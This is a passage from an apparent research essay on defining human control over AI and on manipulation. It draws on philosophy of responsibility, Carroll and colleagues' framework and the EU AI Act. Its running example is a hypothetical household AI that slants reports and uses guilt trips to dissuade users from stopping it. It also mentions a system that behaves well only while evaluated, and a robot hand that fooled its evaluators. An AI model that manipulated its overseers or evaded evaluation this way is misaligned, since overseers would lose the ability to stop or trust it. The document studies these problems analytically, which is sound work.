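In words, her values would change even if her evaluation came out as it would have without the influence. Testing for this requires the same kind of calculation as path-specific objectives, and is just as hard. The graph would also have to separate a message's effect on her evaluation from its other effects. For example, a warning about money may give her a reason to worry and also make her worried without her evaluating that reason.

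Bypassing is too common to ban completely. In another of Mele's examples, Carl has resolved to eat no snacks for six months, but a manipulator flashes hidden messages that give him one extra urge a day. He can always resist the urge and gives in about 5% of the time, or about nine times in six months. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for those snacks depends on whether the urges arose normally. Mele may be right about Carl's responsibility, but the example is less reassuring about human control. If a system gave a million people the same daily urge, they would eat about 50,000 extra snacks a day, though each of them could have refused.

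The condition also leaves much uncovered. In the persuasion example, the prosecutor influences the judge only through her own evaluation, which works perfectly, yet he still steers her by choosing what she gets to evaluate.

### Responsiveness to reasons and ownership

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza combine a test of how someone decides with a test of whether that way of deciding is her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) summarise their account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. A person has "guidance control" over an action if the mechanism that produces it, such as her ordinary deliberation, meets two conditions:

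- It is moderately responsive to reasons. In a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it can recognise strong reasons to act or refrain and lead her to do so. An agoraphobic who sees someone outside in need of rescue may recognise the reason to help and still be unable to leave the house.
- It is her own, meaning that she has taken responsibility for it. She sees that her decisions affect the world and that others may judge her for this, and she bases these views on evidence. Someone who knowingly settles a matter by tossing a coin must accept the blame for the result.

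The world model would need variables for how the person sees her own decisions and an equation from reasons to decisions, which a verifier could evaluate in many situations. Whether the mechanism counts as responsive to reasons may depend on how the designer describes it. Described as "deciding on the basis of this report", it does not respond to reasons, because 5% of household users stop the system after the slanted report whether or not they have reason to. Described as "ordinary deliberation", it does, because the same users would react to the fees if they saw them. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, mentions the objection that people can choose such descriptions to get the answer they want, though he thinks the account generally avoids it.

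His own objection is that a manipulator could implant a mechanism that responds to reasons and also induce the attitudes that make up ownership. According to Pereboom, Fischer and Ravizza acknowledge that these attitudes could be induced in this way.

### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom's four-case argument builds several of these conditions into one person. Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. His desire to kill her conforms to his second-order desires, he acts in character, and the desire is not irresistible. His reasoning responds to reasons, and he sometimes regulates his behaviour by moral ones. All of this is true in each of four cases, which differ only in how he comes to reason as he does:

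1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning more selfish, and they know that he will therefore decide to kill White. He would not have done so otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time. They cannot control him afterwards, but the programming leads him to the same decision.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to prevent it.
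4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature together leave only one possible future.

The argument starts from the intuition that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. Having the neuroscientists do their work earlier does not seem to make him responsible, so he is not responsible in Case 2 either. Case 3 replaces the neuroscientists with a more ordinary cause, and Case 4 replaces that local cause with causes that operate everywhere. If none of these changes matters, Plum is not responsible in Case 4, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in any of the cases because causes beyond his control determine his decision.

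In an earlier version of Case 1, the neuroscientists produced all of Plum's mental states, moment by moment. Critics objected that Plum was then not acting at all. Pereboom therefore reduced the intervention to one press of a button, and he compares its effect to that of a bad smell or disappointing news on someone's judgement.

He also specified that, in the actual situation, Plum will kill White if the button adds 15 units of selfishness, so the neuroscientists add exactly 15. If Plum had just received an unusually large pay rise, getting him to kill White would have taken 16 units, and he would have refrained. His reasoning therefore still responds to circumstances, and nothing forces him. The equipment cannot add more than 15 units, so Plum's lack of responsibility cannot be due to the neuroscientists being ready to add more if necessary.

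This detail is a problem for testing, because an auditor who varied Plum's circumstances and watched his decisions would find him responsive to reasons. An AI system that pushed each person only as much as necessary would also pass, because small changes in her situation would still change her decision.

If Pereboom is right, a control predicate that depends only on a person's psychology at the time she chooses must classify all four cases the same way. It must either count the neuroscientists' victim as in control or, in a deterministic world, count no one as in control. Pereboom says the argument is not "rationally coercive" and grants that people who do not share his intuitions may still be rational.

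### Accepting that Plum may be responsible

Philosophers call a reply to such arguments hard-line if it says that the manipulated person is responsible, and soft-line if it finds a relevant difference between her and an ordinary person. McKenna recommends the hard line to compatibilists, who think responsibility is compatible with determinism. A soft-line reply usually names a condition that the victim doesn't meet. Opponents can then revise the story so that she meets it, and sooner or later compatibilists will face a victim who meets all their conditions.

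McKenna replies by taking the four cases in reverse order. In Case 4, Plum is as complex as anyone we might meet. He can feel remorse or pride, and he had a normal moral upbringing. Someone who has not yet taken a side should treat his responsibility as an open question, since that is what the argument is supposed to settle. If there is no relevant difference between neighbouring cases, the question is also open in Case 1. McKenna claims only that it is not clear that Plum isn't responsible there, which is enough to cast doubt on the argument's first premise.

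Pereboom answered that an open-minded person should use clear cases to settle unclear ones, and that Case 1 is clearer than Case 4. McKenna concedes that Case 1 has some force but thinks that examples from real life support the opposite view. A religious conversion or the birth of a child can change people's values suddenly, without their consent, and we still hold them responsible. McKenna describes a woman, Ann, who learned to treasure life because she watched a parent die slowly when she was a child. She regards this history as a source of her freedom. Pereboom accepts that such cases count against his view.

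The reply is more useful to compatibilists than to designers, because the neuroscientists decided whether White would die, whether or not Plum is to blame. People can share responsibility for an outcome without this settling who controlled it. De Marco and Cyr report Fischer's suggestion that our intuitions about manipulated people respond to their lack of autonomy, and that responsibility does not require autonomy. On that view, a user could be responsible for leaving the household system running even though the choice was not autonomous.

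### Looking for a difference

Soft-line replies place the difference either in the victim's history or in the manipulator. Bypassing is the main historical answer. It works well for Sally and also covers Natalie, who undergoes the same change because of a freak electromagnetic storm. But it has trouble with Mele's story of Ernie, in which a goddess who knows the laws of nature and the state of the universe creates the zygote that becomes Ernie so that he will perform a particular action 30 years later. Many people doubt that he is fully responsible for that action, yet nothing bypassed his judgement, because he had none when the goddess created the zygote.

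Manipulator-focused views easily explain Ernie's case but have trouble with Natalie's, since a storm is not a manipulator. Gideon Yaffe's version is the most suggestive for engineers. He compares two people who grow up in the same isolated conditions, one because a manipulator wants to make him docile and the other through bad luck. If the victim of manipulation began to develop differently, the manipulator would notice and bring him back on course, whereas nothing would stop the unlucky person. The victim therefore has fewer possible lives open to him.

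A verifier could test for this by intervening on a simulated user, for example by making her more confident with money, and checking whether the system responded by undermining her confidence. The world model would need the system's whole policy, including messages it would send only if people strayed. But teachers also correct students who go wrong, so the test would flag good teaching too.

De Marco and Cyr also argue that manipulation can undermine freedom without continued monitoring. If Sally's psychologists died as soon as they had implanted her new values, she would seem no freer. They add that a powerful enough manipulator can do all the planning in advance.

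The other difficulty comes from a kind of example Frankfurt introduced in 1969. A neuroscientist watches Frank's brain and is ready to intervene if Frank is not going to make a certain choice. Frank makes that choice for his own reasons, so the neuroscientist does nothing. Frank seems responsible for the choice even though the neuroscientist was monitoring him and would have corrected him.

A person's choice can be her own even when she has little control over the outcome. Suppose the household system sends the slanted report only to users who are about to stop it. A user who was going to continue receives nothing, so no one has influenced her, and her choice passes every test of endorsement and history. But if she had been about to stop the system, the report would have dissuaded her 95% of the time. An auditor would have to examine what the system would have done if she had chosen differently,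 as well as what it did.

Some of these problems arise even without determinism. In a case from De Marco and Cyr's survey, manipulators change Paru's values much as they changed Sally's. She dislikes her twin neighbours, and chance determines whether she kills one, kills the other or falls unconscious. She still does not seem responsible for the killing. Proof that a system leaves people's choices unpredictable would therefore not show that those people are in control.

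Buckareff's *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) takes the soft-line reply further, arguing that direct manipulation changes the causal process itself, so the result is no longer an exercise of the victim's intentional agency. This may apply to a button that alters someone's brain, but it is harder to apply to a system that sends reports, because the user reads them, thinks and decides.

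Manipulator-focused views also raise the question of what the manipulator is trying to do, which leads to definitions based on intent.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt Fischer and Ravizza's conditions to machines. They discuss meaningful human control, a principle from the debate on autonomous weapons. Under this principle, humans should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on affects the outcome but lacks the information or options to control it.

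They treat the human and the machine together as one decision mechanism. Their tracking condition, which replaces responsiveness to reasons, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which someone knows a fact only if her belief would have been different had the fact been different. They illustrate it with a program that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow. It did well on the photographs it had, but it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

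In the household example, the relevant reasons are those for the system to stop or continue, as the user would judge them if she knew the facts. Tracking then depends on how often the system stops for users who have reason to stop it and continues for the rest.

| What the system does | Stops when there is reason to stop | Continues when there is reason to continue | Obedient? |
|---|---|---|---|
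| Sends the plain report and follows the choice | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| Sends the slanted report and follows the choice | 5% | 95% | Yes |
| Infers the user's reasons perfectly and ignores her choice | 100% | 100% | No |

Tracking therefore detects the slanted report and would also detect an interface that swapped the outcomes. But it gives the best score to a system that ignores the user's choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would not necessarily object, since they hold that control does not require anyone to steer the system directly. A designer who wants people to be able to correct the system's mistakes would also have to require that the system obey them.

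The definition also leaves open whose reasons count. A system can be under meaningful human control if it tracks the reasons of its designers, operators or legislators. A household system that slanted its reports because the company wanted to keep its customers would track the company's reasons well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven emphasise that which reasons are relevant is a moral question. Control in their sense does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war may have meaningful control over an unlawful attack.

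The tracing condition replaces ownership. It requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand the system's capabilities and possible effects on the world, and also understands that others may hold her responsible for those effects. The same person must meet both parts. If programmers know a weapon's limits but expect commanders to take responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

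Tracing adds a knowledge requirement to input-based definitions. It also gives designers a duty not to make it unduly hard for users to check what the system does. A report that gives the fees only on a linked page seems to breach that duty.

### When the system has shaped the reasons

Neither condition settles how to judge a system that has influenced the reasons it tracks. If the system makes users dependent and then sends the plain report, it tracks their current wishes as well as the honest system does, but not their original ones. The tracking condition does not specify which wishes to use.

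The match between a system and a person's reasons can improve because the system changes or because her reasons do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that designers can make it easier for a system to track human reasons by changing the environment, for instance by giving self-driving cars their own lanes so that they never meet cyclists. This is sensible for roads, but when the environment includes the person whose reasons the system must track, the same approach would mean changing her reasons to ones that are easier to satisfy.

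They introduce tracing with manipulation in mind, comparing a system without it to a brainwashed person whose behaviour responds to somebody's reasons but not to her own. But ownership in Fischer and Ravizza's account concerns the person's own way of deciding, whereas tracing concerns someone's understanding of the machine. A company engineer who knew that the household system made users anxious, and accepted that people might blame her for it, would satisfy the tracing condition without making the users any freer. Tracing helps more when nobody has noticed the effect, because the condition then fails until someone at least understands what the system does to people.

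A later paper by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, tries to give designers more guidance on which reasons to track. It applies the tracking condition to cars that can switch between human and automated driving, compares it with a model of control from traffic psychology, and develops a framework that sorts reasons and agents by how they relate to the vehicle's behaviour. For example, a driver's plan to reach work and her intention to overtake are both reasons, but they concern different parts of the journey. These distinctions make the condition easier to apply, but they do not establish where the driver's plans came from.

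Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, comes closer to addressing the problem by distinguishing two meanings of "reasons". Motivating reasons are the considerations that move someone to act, while normative reasons are those that count for or against an action. He argues that a system under meaningful human control must track normative reasons. This would help with the dependent users, because making them anxious changes their motivating reasons, but the fees still count against the service.

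However, the designers would then have to know which considerations really count, and input-based definitions don't require this. Some normative reasons also depend on what a person cares about. A cheap piano lesson is a good reason to spend an afternoon in town for someone who loves music, but not for someone who has lost interest in it. A system that changes what a person cares about therefore also changes these reasons.

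## Defining manipulation by intent, concealment and harm

Authenticity conditions require a judgement about which of a person's desires are her own. A designer can avoid that question by examining the influencer's conduct instead: what the system did, why it did it, and whether the person knew. Carroll and colleagues take this approach in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, where they sort earlier definitions of manipulation along four axes:

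- Incentive: whether the system gains from changing the person.
- Intent: whether it acts in order to change her.
- Covertness: how far she is unaware of the ways in which it is trying to change her.
- Harm: whether the change leaves her worse off.

"Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems" says that a system manipulates someone if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change her, and does so intentionally and covertly. This definition doesn't require the system to harm her.

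### Incentives and the words "as if"

The test for an incentive uses a causal influence diagram, a causal graph that also marks the system's decisions and its utility. A system has a control incentive over a variable if a path runs from its decision through that variable to its utility. If the household system earns money from each user who continues, the path is

report → user's choice → system keeps running → earnings

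so the system has a control incentive over her choice. A designer can see this in the graph before the system has sent a single report.

However, a system with a harmless objective can have the same incentive. If the household system instead earned a point whenever a user got the outcome she wanted, it would still affect its score through her choice, but it would do best by sending the plain report. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a program that decides the order of a student's mathematics exercises. The program has an incentive to change what the student believes, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive.

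The definition includes the words "as if" because a system can behave manipulatively without any training objective. One example is an untrained recommender whose random initial settings happen to make it influence users covertly, in many different situations, in ways that keep them watching. Because it hasn't been trained, it has no incentive in the strict sense.

But these words could make the definition far too broad because, as Holtman pointed out, any behaviour is optimal for some reward function. Carroll and colleagues suggest counting only objectives that describe the behaviour compactly. For example, if the household system slants the report for every user who seems about to stop it, the objective "keep users from stopping" predicts many reports. If it slants one report, to user 613, and otherwise chooses at random, an objective that predicts this has to specify user 613. That objective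 is about as long as a description of the behaviour itself, so it explains nothing. Carroll and colleagues therefore classify a system that covertly influences one person in one situation, and otherwise acts randomly, as probably not manipulative.

This is sensible for recommenders with millions of users but less suitable for human control, since a system might need to mislead an overseer only once. An auditor who saw a single misleading report could not easily tell whether it was deliberate.

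### Tests of intent

Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if one can understand its behaviour as the result of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They mean this as a claim about behaviour, not consciousness or moral status. They discuss two ways to test for intent.

The first comes from Hal Ashton, one of the four researchers, who adapted it from criminal law. A system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The second adapts Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A tester can therefore change what an action does and see whether the system responds.

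We can apply the second test to two versions of the household system. The first version earns 10 points for each user who continues. The second version uses causal indifference, so it earns 10 points whatever users choose. Both earn another 0.1 points from an advertisement linked to the slanted report. The tester varies how simulated users respond to the slanted report, while half of users always continue after the plain one.

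| Users who continue after the slanted report | What the first system sends | What the second system sends |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in the original example | Slanted report (9.6 points against 5) | Slanted report (10.1 against 10) |
| 50%, the same as after the plain report | Slanted report (5.1 against 5) | Slanted report (10.1 against 10) |
| 5% | Plain report (5 against 0.6) | Slanted report (10.1 against 10) |

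The first system stops slanting its reports when slanting drives users away, which suggests that keeping users was part of its purpose. The second never responds to the effect on users. A tester who had only removed the effect, as in the middle row, would have found no difference between the systems, because the advertisement alone was enough to justify the slanted report. The test's reliability therefore depends on which changes the tester chooses. The test also works only if the system can learn about each change. A trained network with fixed behaviour may carry on as before unless the tester informs or retrains it.

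The second system is also a counterexample to using intent as a test of human control, because it keeps just as many users without intending to. Carroll and colleagues mention the philosopher Marcia Baron's broader view that a manipulator need only intend some aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. On that view, a system that pursued advertising income without regard to its effect on users might count as manipulative, but the designer would have to decide which effects it should have taken into account.

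### Hidden influence and its critics

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) made concealment central to their account of online manipulation. They regard manipulation as hidden, intentional influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Such influence threatens autonomy even without force, because people cannot consent to influence they don't know about and may fail to resist it.

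Carroll and colleagues also treat covertness as necessary for manipulation. In their terms, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if she meaningfully agrees to it, and coercion if it succeeds without her agreement.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, write that the field's most influential view defines manipulation as hidden influence, but they point out that guilt trips do not fit this definition. Suppose a user is about to stop the household system, and it writes that it has worked hard for her all month and that stopping it now would be cruel. She may see what the message is meant to do and still give in. This does not seem to be coercion either, because coercion usually means leaving someone only one acceptable option, and she could still stop the system. Franklin and colleagues therefore consider covertness a useful but imperfect proxy for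 manipulation.

Covertness is also hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues warn that people may be wrong about what a system is doing, and that asking them whether it changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes. They suggest instead measuring how well people understand how the system works.

Another test would be to tell some users how the system chooses its reports and see whether they respond differently. If users of the household system learned that it always sends the slanted report, they might ignore the report and rely on their general impressions. The share who continue would then fall from 95% to 50%, which would show that the influence depended on their ignorance. But the test would not detect the guilt trip if users already understood it, or the prosecutor's influence on the judge, who already knows his method.

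Telling people they are dealing with an AI system is not enough to make its influence open. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that chatbots can reinforce a bad emotional state over weeks or months of seemingly insignificant conversations, harming even people who know they are talking to an AI. He also cites growing evidence that labels identifying a system as AI can increase users' trust in it.

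### Harm and the comparison it requires

Carroll and colleagues cite a counterfactual definition of harm by Richens and colleagues, under which an action harms someone overall if she would have been better off without it. This definition requires a baseline, and the household example shows how much the result depends on the choice of baseline. The figures below are for 1,000 users who receive the slanted report, half of whom want to stop.

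| What the system would have done otherwise | Users who lose the outcome they want | Users who gain it | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the plain report | 425 | 25 | −400 |
| Sent nothing | 275 | 175 | −100 |
| Ignored users and always continued | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The same report is very harmful, mildly harmful or harmless overall, depending on which alternative it is compared with. The table gives net changes within each group of users and counts every outcome equally. Carroll and colleagues think the main difficulty with the harm axis is that it requires value judgements, since people will disagree politically about which changes in beliefs are harmful.

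Trickery can also be harmless. Suppose the household system tells a forgetful user that a bill due on Thursday is due on Monday, and she avoids a late fee. The system deliberately misled her, but she is better off. Carroll and colleagues do not require harm, so their definition can count this as manipulation. They acknowledge that it may also include some beneficial nudges, such as making organ donation the default. Leaving harm out seems right for a definition of control, because a person can lose control of a decision and still benefit from the result.

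### How EU law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes the opposite choice: it requires harm but not concealment. As adopted, Article 5(1)(a) prohibits a practice that meets four conditions, which the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
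2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats this as a fifth condition. Violations can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

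The Commission published the guidelines in February 2025. They are not binding, and *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* states that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the guidelines clarify how the Act treats each axis.

The prohibition on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can apply even if no human meant the system to manipulate anyone. Citing Carroll and colleagues, the guidelines give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data. They also mention systems that learn to exploit human feedback. However, a system whose manipulation is only incidental falls outside this category if the provider has taken appropriate measures to prevent and reduce reasonably likely significant harm.

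Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist, so a guilt trip could qualify in principle. The guidelines also draw on consumer law, under which accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the decision. The slanted report could therefore be misleading even though it contains no false statement.

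The harm requirement is much harder to meet. The guidelines consider the harm's severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and how vulnerable the affected people are, but they also require material and significant effects on individuals. A household system that cost each user a few pounds in unwanted fees would probably not meet this requirement, even if it had steered nearly all of them, though other laws, such as those on unfair commercial practices, might still apply. The Act therefore does not provide a general test of whether people are in control of their decisions.

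The prohibition also focuses on behaviour. Franklin and colleagues, commenting on the European Parliament's June 2023 version, wanted it to cover preferences too. They worried that a system could change what people want now and affect their behaviour only much later, when nobody would connect the two. The guidelines partly address this concern by including influence on how people form their opinions and values. But Article 5(1)(a) still requires a distorted decision and significant harm, and both would be hard to trace back to a month of worrying messages.

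### When the manipulated person is the overseer

Article 5(1)(a) covers harm to people other than the person whose decision the system distorted. It could therefore apply if a system on the market manipulated an overseer into leaving it running and this seriously harmed someone else. The guidelines give a related example of a system that learns to detect when someone is evaluating it and suspends its undesirable behaviour until the evaluation ends. They describe this as particularly dangerous because it defeats external human oversight, and the Act may prohibit it if significant harm is reasonably likely.

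But overseers also make important decisions before a system reaches the market. Franklin and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand trained with human feedback to grasp a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to have grasped the ball, and the human evaluators approved. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Act does not apply to research, development or testing before a system is on the market or in service, except for tests in real-world conditions. The prohibition would therefore generally not cover a system that misled its evaluators during training, although the company would have to comply once it released the system.

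The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which lists loss of control and harmful manipulation as separate risks. Separating them is reasonable for many purposes, since a chatbot can defraud pensioners while remaining under its developer's control, and a system can copy itself to another server without persuading anyone. But the two risks overlap when a system manipulates the person who decides whether to stop it.

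A developer who assessed manipulation and loss of control separately could miss this. The developer might test for manipulation by measuring how far the system shifts the opinions of members of the public, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, and for loss of control by checking that the system always stops on request. The household system would pass the second test, and the first would not reveal whether it could dissuade an overseer from asking it to stop. The developer would have to test that directly, with trained overseers making real decisions about the system.

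### What these tests could add to a control predicate

A designer could combine obedience with a ban on manipulation as Carroll and colleagues define it. People would then count as in control only if the system followed their requests and did not intentionally and covertly influence them. The world model would need more variables than obedience alone requires, and some of the tests could not be done with only a record of the system's behaviour.

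| Test | What the world model must include | What the tester needs from the system |
|---|---|---|
| Control incentive | Every path from the system's decisions through the person to its utility | Its training objective |
| Intent | How the system would act if its influence had different effects | Its responses to simulated changes, or access to its internals |
| Covertness | What the person knows about how the system influences her | An accurate account of its methods, which may require access to its internals |
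| Harm | The person's welfare and a baseline | A record of its actions |

Access to a system's internals helps most with judging intent. Carroll and colleagues note that access to a system's utility function and world model would make it easier to establish what the system foresees and what benefits it. Without that access, a tester might examine the system's internal representations or even ask a language model about its aims. Behavioural tests can also work, but a system that recognises an evaluation could pass by behaving differently during it. Examining the internals might reveal this if the tester could interpret them. Carroll and colleagues warn that the system's concepts may differ from ours, in which case a tester might not recognise its planning as planning to influence anyone.

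The combined predicate would not count people as in control if their household system slanted its reports to keep them as users. But it would still count them as in control if the system slanted the same reports for the sake of an advertisement, used an open guilt trip, or chose its tests as the prosecutor did, with the judge's full knowledge. A ban on manipulation therefore does not guarantee that people's own wishes determine the outcome.

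## Why counsel and manipulation are hard to separate formally

Each condition so far has either permitted some manipulation or forbidden some counsel (influence that people would accept, such as good advice). *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that current frameworks do not reliably distinguish helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation. There are general reasons to expect this problem with any formula that doesn't include information about what people really want, though the right formula may just not have been found yet.

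### Influence of equal size

A limit on how much a system may change people's choices can fail to separate counsel from manipulation. In the household example, people who want to stop the system do so with probability 0.6 if they receive no report, and the plain report raises this to 0.9. Suppose a mildly slanted report lowers it to 0.3. Both reports change the probability by 0.3, so any such limit allows both or forbids both. The plain report is the good advice only because these people want to stop the system.

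Other measures of size can give worse results. Relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, puts the plain report at

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.4) = 0.326 bits

from silence, and the slanted report at 0.265 bits. A limit of 0.3 bits would forbid the good advice and permit the slant.

A designer who doesn't know what each user wants might look at totals instead. Suppose the mild slant pushes everyone toward continuing, so it also helps users who want to continue. If half of users want each outcome, the results are as follows.

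| | No report | Plain report | Mild slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who want to stop and do | 60% | 90% | 30% |
| People who want to continue and do | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| All users who continue | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| All users who get what they want | 60% | 90% | 60% |

In this example, only the slant changes how many users continue. But if the service were so poor that 90% of users wanted to stop, the plain report would raise the share who stop from 58% to 82%. A rule against changing how many users continue would then prohibit honest criticism of the service.

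Real persuasion can be just as symmetrical. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI system argue for or against it. Their first experiment involved 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant.

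Belief moved by at least 40 points for 16% of participants when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Since fact-checks classified 91% of the theories as false, a ban on shifts this large would have blocked corrections more often than deceptions. Costello and colleagues could tell which direction was wrong by checking the theories against evidence, but a designer has no comparable way to check what someone wants.

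### Four baselines

A formula could instead use a baseline, and count influence towards it as counsel and influence away from it as manipulation. The table shows how four candidate baselines would probably classify the plain report and the month of worrying messages that made users dependent.

| Baseline | Plain report | Worrying messages |
|---|---|---|
| What the person would choose if the system were silent | Manipulation | Manipulation |
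| What she wanted at the start | Counsel | Manipulation |
| What she would conclude after ideal reflection | Counsel | Manipulation, if reflection removes the anxiety |
| What she approves of afterwards | Counsel | Counsel |

Harms's penalty on changing values uses the silent system. In a comment on Steven Byrnes's post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he defended the penalty by limiting it to terminal values, the things people want for their own sake. A system could then tell someone that a shop is closed, since this changes only her plans. It should not change how much she cares about pigs by telling her intense stories about their suffering.

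A baseline that covers users' choices forbids the plain report. Limiting the baseline to their terminal values allows a lot of useful information, but it also allows the slanted report, because that report changes what users decide without changing what they ultimately care about.

The person's earlier self seems to do better, but it may already have been under someone's influence, as Bob was when he started out as a conspiracy theorist. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggests relying on advance consent, which can turn manipulation into therapy or coaching. Another replies that a fair number of people who agree to therapy or coaching later feel manipulated. People who consent in advance are predicting that the changes will be good, and they can be wrong.

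One baseline is ideal reflection, meaning what someone would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. Byrnes considers it worth exploring but asks whether such reflection has a definite result, whether unlimited time might drive people mad, and how many would reach true beliefs.

The result may also depend on the order in which people consider things. A commenter gives the example of experiences that change how much someone cares about cats compared with dogs. The first experience moves her by 1/2 a point, and each later one has half the effect of the one before. Three experiences that favour cats followed by three that favour dogs leave her 0.77 points towards cats, while the same six in the opposite order leave her 0.77 points towards dogs. The question of what she would conclude after considering everything therefore has no single answer until someone chooses the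 order.

A person's later approval doesn't reliably separate counsel from manipulation, since successful brainwashing leaves its victim glad that it happened. Approval also depends on when the person is asked. Costello and colleagues had an AI promote conspiracy theories to participants, then told them that it had misled them and used a second AI conversation to correct its false claims. Belief in the theories fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. Participants would presumably have judged the first conversation differently before and after the second.

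Ratings given right after a conversation are not a reliable guide either. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than those against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5), and they rated the AI that argued for the theories as more collaborative. But across all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the AI argued as instructed, participants gave somewhat higher overall ratings to the AI that argued against the theories.

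According to a commenter's tentative summary, the Alignment Research Center has proposed as a remedy that a system should act only if the person's possible future selves approve on the whole, including those from futures in which it acted differently. For example, an advertisement might be so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants a world full of paperclips. Most future selves would not have seen it and would be horrified by the result, so the system would not show it.

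The answer then depends on how much weight each future gets. For example, if one experience would move someone 1 point towards cats and nothing would move her back, giving equal weight to the futures with and without that experience implies a change of half a point. The commenter acknowledges that choosing the weights is difficult.

### Proofs about a model of people

Even a correct definition of manipulation would need a model of how people respond to messages, and a proof about that model might not hold for real people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro could influence the views of 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India on public policy, investments or nutritional supplements. For each topic and each of four measures of belief or behaviour, the results differed significantly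 between at least two countries. A model of people fitted in one country may therefore be wrong in another.

Individuals within a country also differ. Costello and colleagues estimated how much a person's belief in a conspiracy theory would depend on whether the AI argued for or against it. The difference was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 points for the most movable quarter. A limit based on the average participant would not protect the second group.

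The cautious approach of Dalrymple and colleagues checks every behaviour in a broad class, so it would not rely on an average person. But a class broad enough to include everyone would probably include someone whom an honest report would mislead, so the verifier might have to reject that report too.

A limit on individual messages also allows small effects to add up. Suppose a verifier proves that no message can change the probability that a user stops the system by more than 1 percentage point. Thirty daily messages could still lower it from 0.6 to 0.3, the same as the mild slant. If the messages pushed in random directions, their combined effect would typically be about 5 points, so a steady drift might be a warning sign. However, a month of honest reports about a bad service would also cause a steady drift.

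The designer could limit the total change since the start of the month. This would stop the drift, but it would also make the person's earlier self the baseline and cut off honest advice after the same 30 points.

### Choices with no earlier cause

Byrnes gives a more fundamental reason why these definitions keep failing. He is trying to design AI with motives loosely inspired by human social instincts and would like to give it a precise concept of manipulation, but he doubts that a useful one exists.

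The argument starts with how people usually think about choice. When someone's behaviour is hard to predict, we tend to treat the unpredictability as part of their nature rather than as a gap in our knowledge. We explain their actions by what they want, and imagine that nothing earlier caused those wants. If Bob lies to a woman about what a button does and she presses it, we trace the press to Bob's will and say he manipulated her. If nobody interfered, we trace it to her own will and stop there.

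People's wants have causes, and learning about them weakens the impression that a choice began with the person. Someone who learns that a hormone from their empty stomach makes them want food may feel slightly controlled by it. A system that could predict people very well would see causes behind even their deepest desires. Byrnes compares such a system's dealings with people to balancing a pile of rocks, where the idea of letting the rocks decide for themselves makes no sense. He therefore expects that a desire not to manipulate people would affect a system less and less as it came to understand them better.

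The formula for obedience relies on a precise version of this uncaused choice, because it sets the person's request by intervention.

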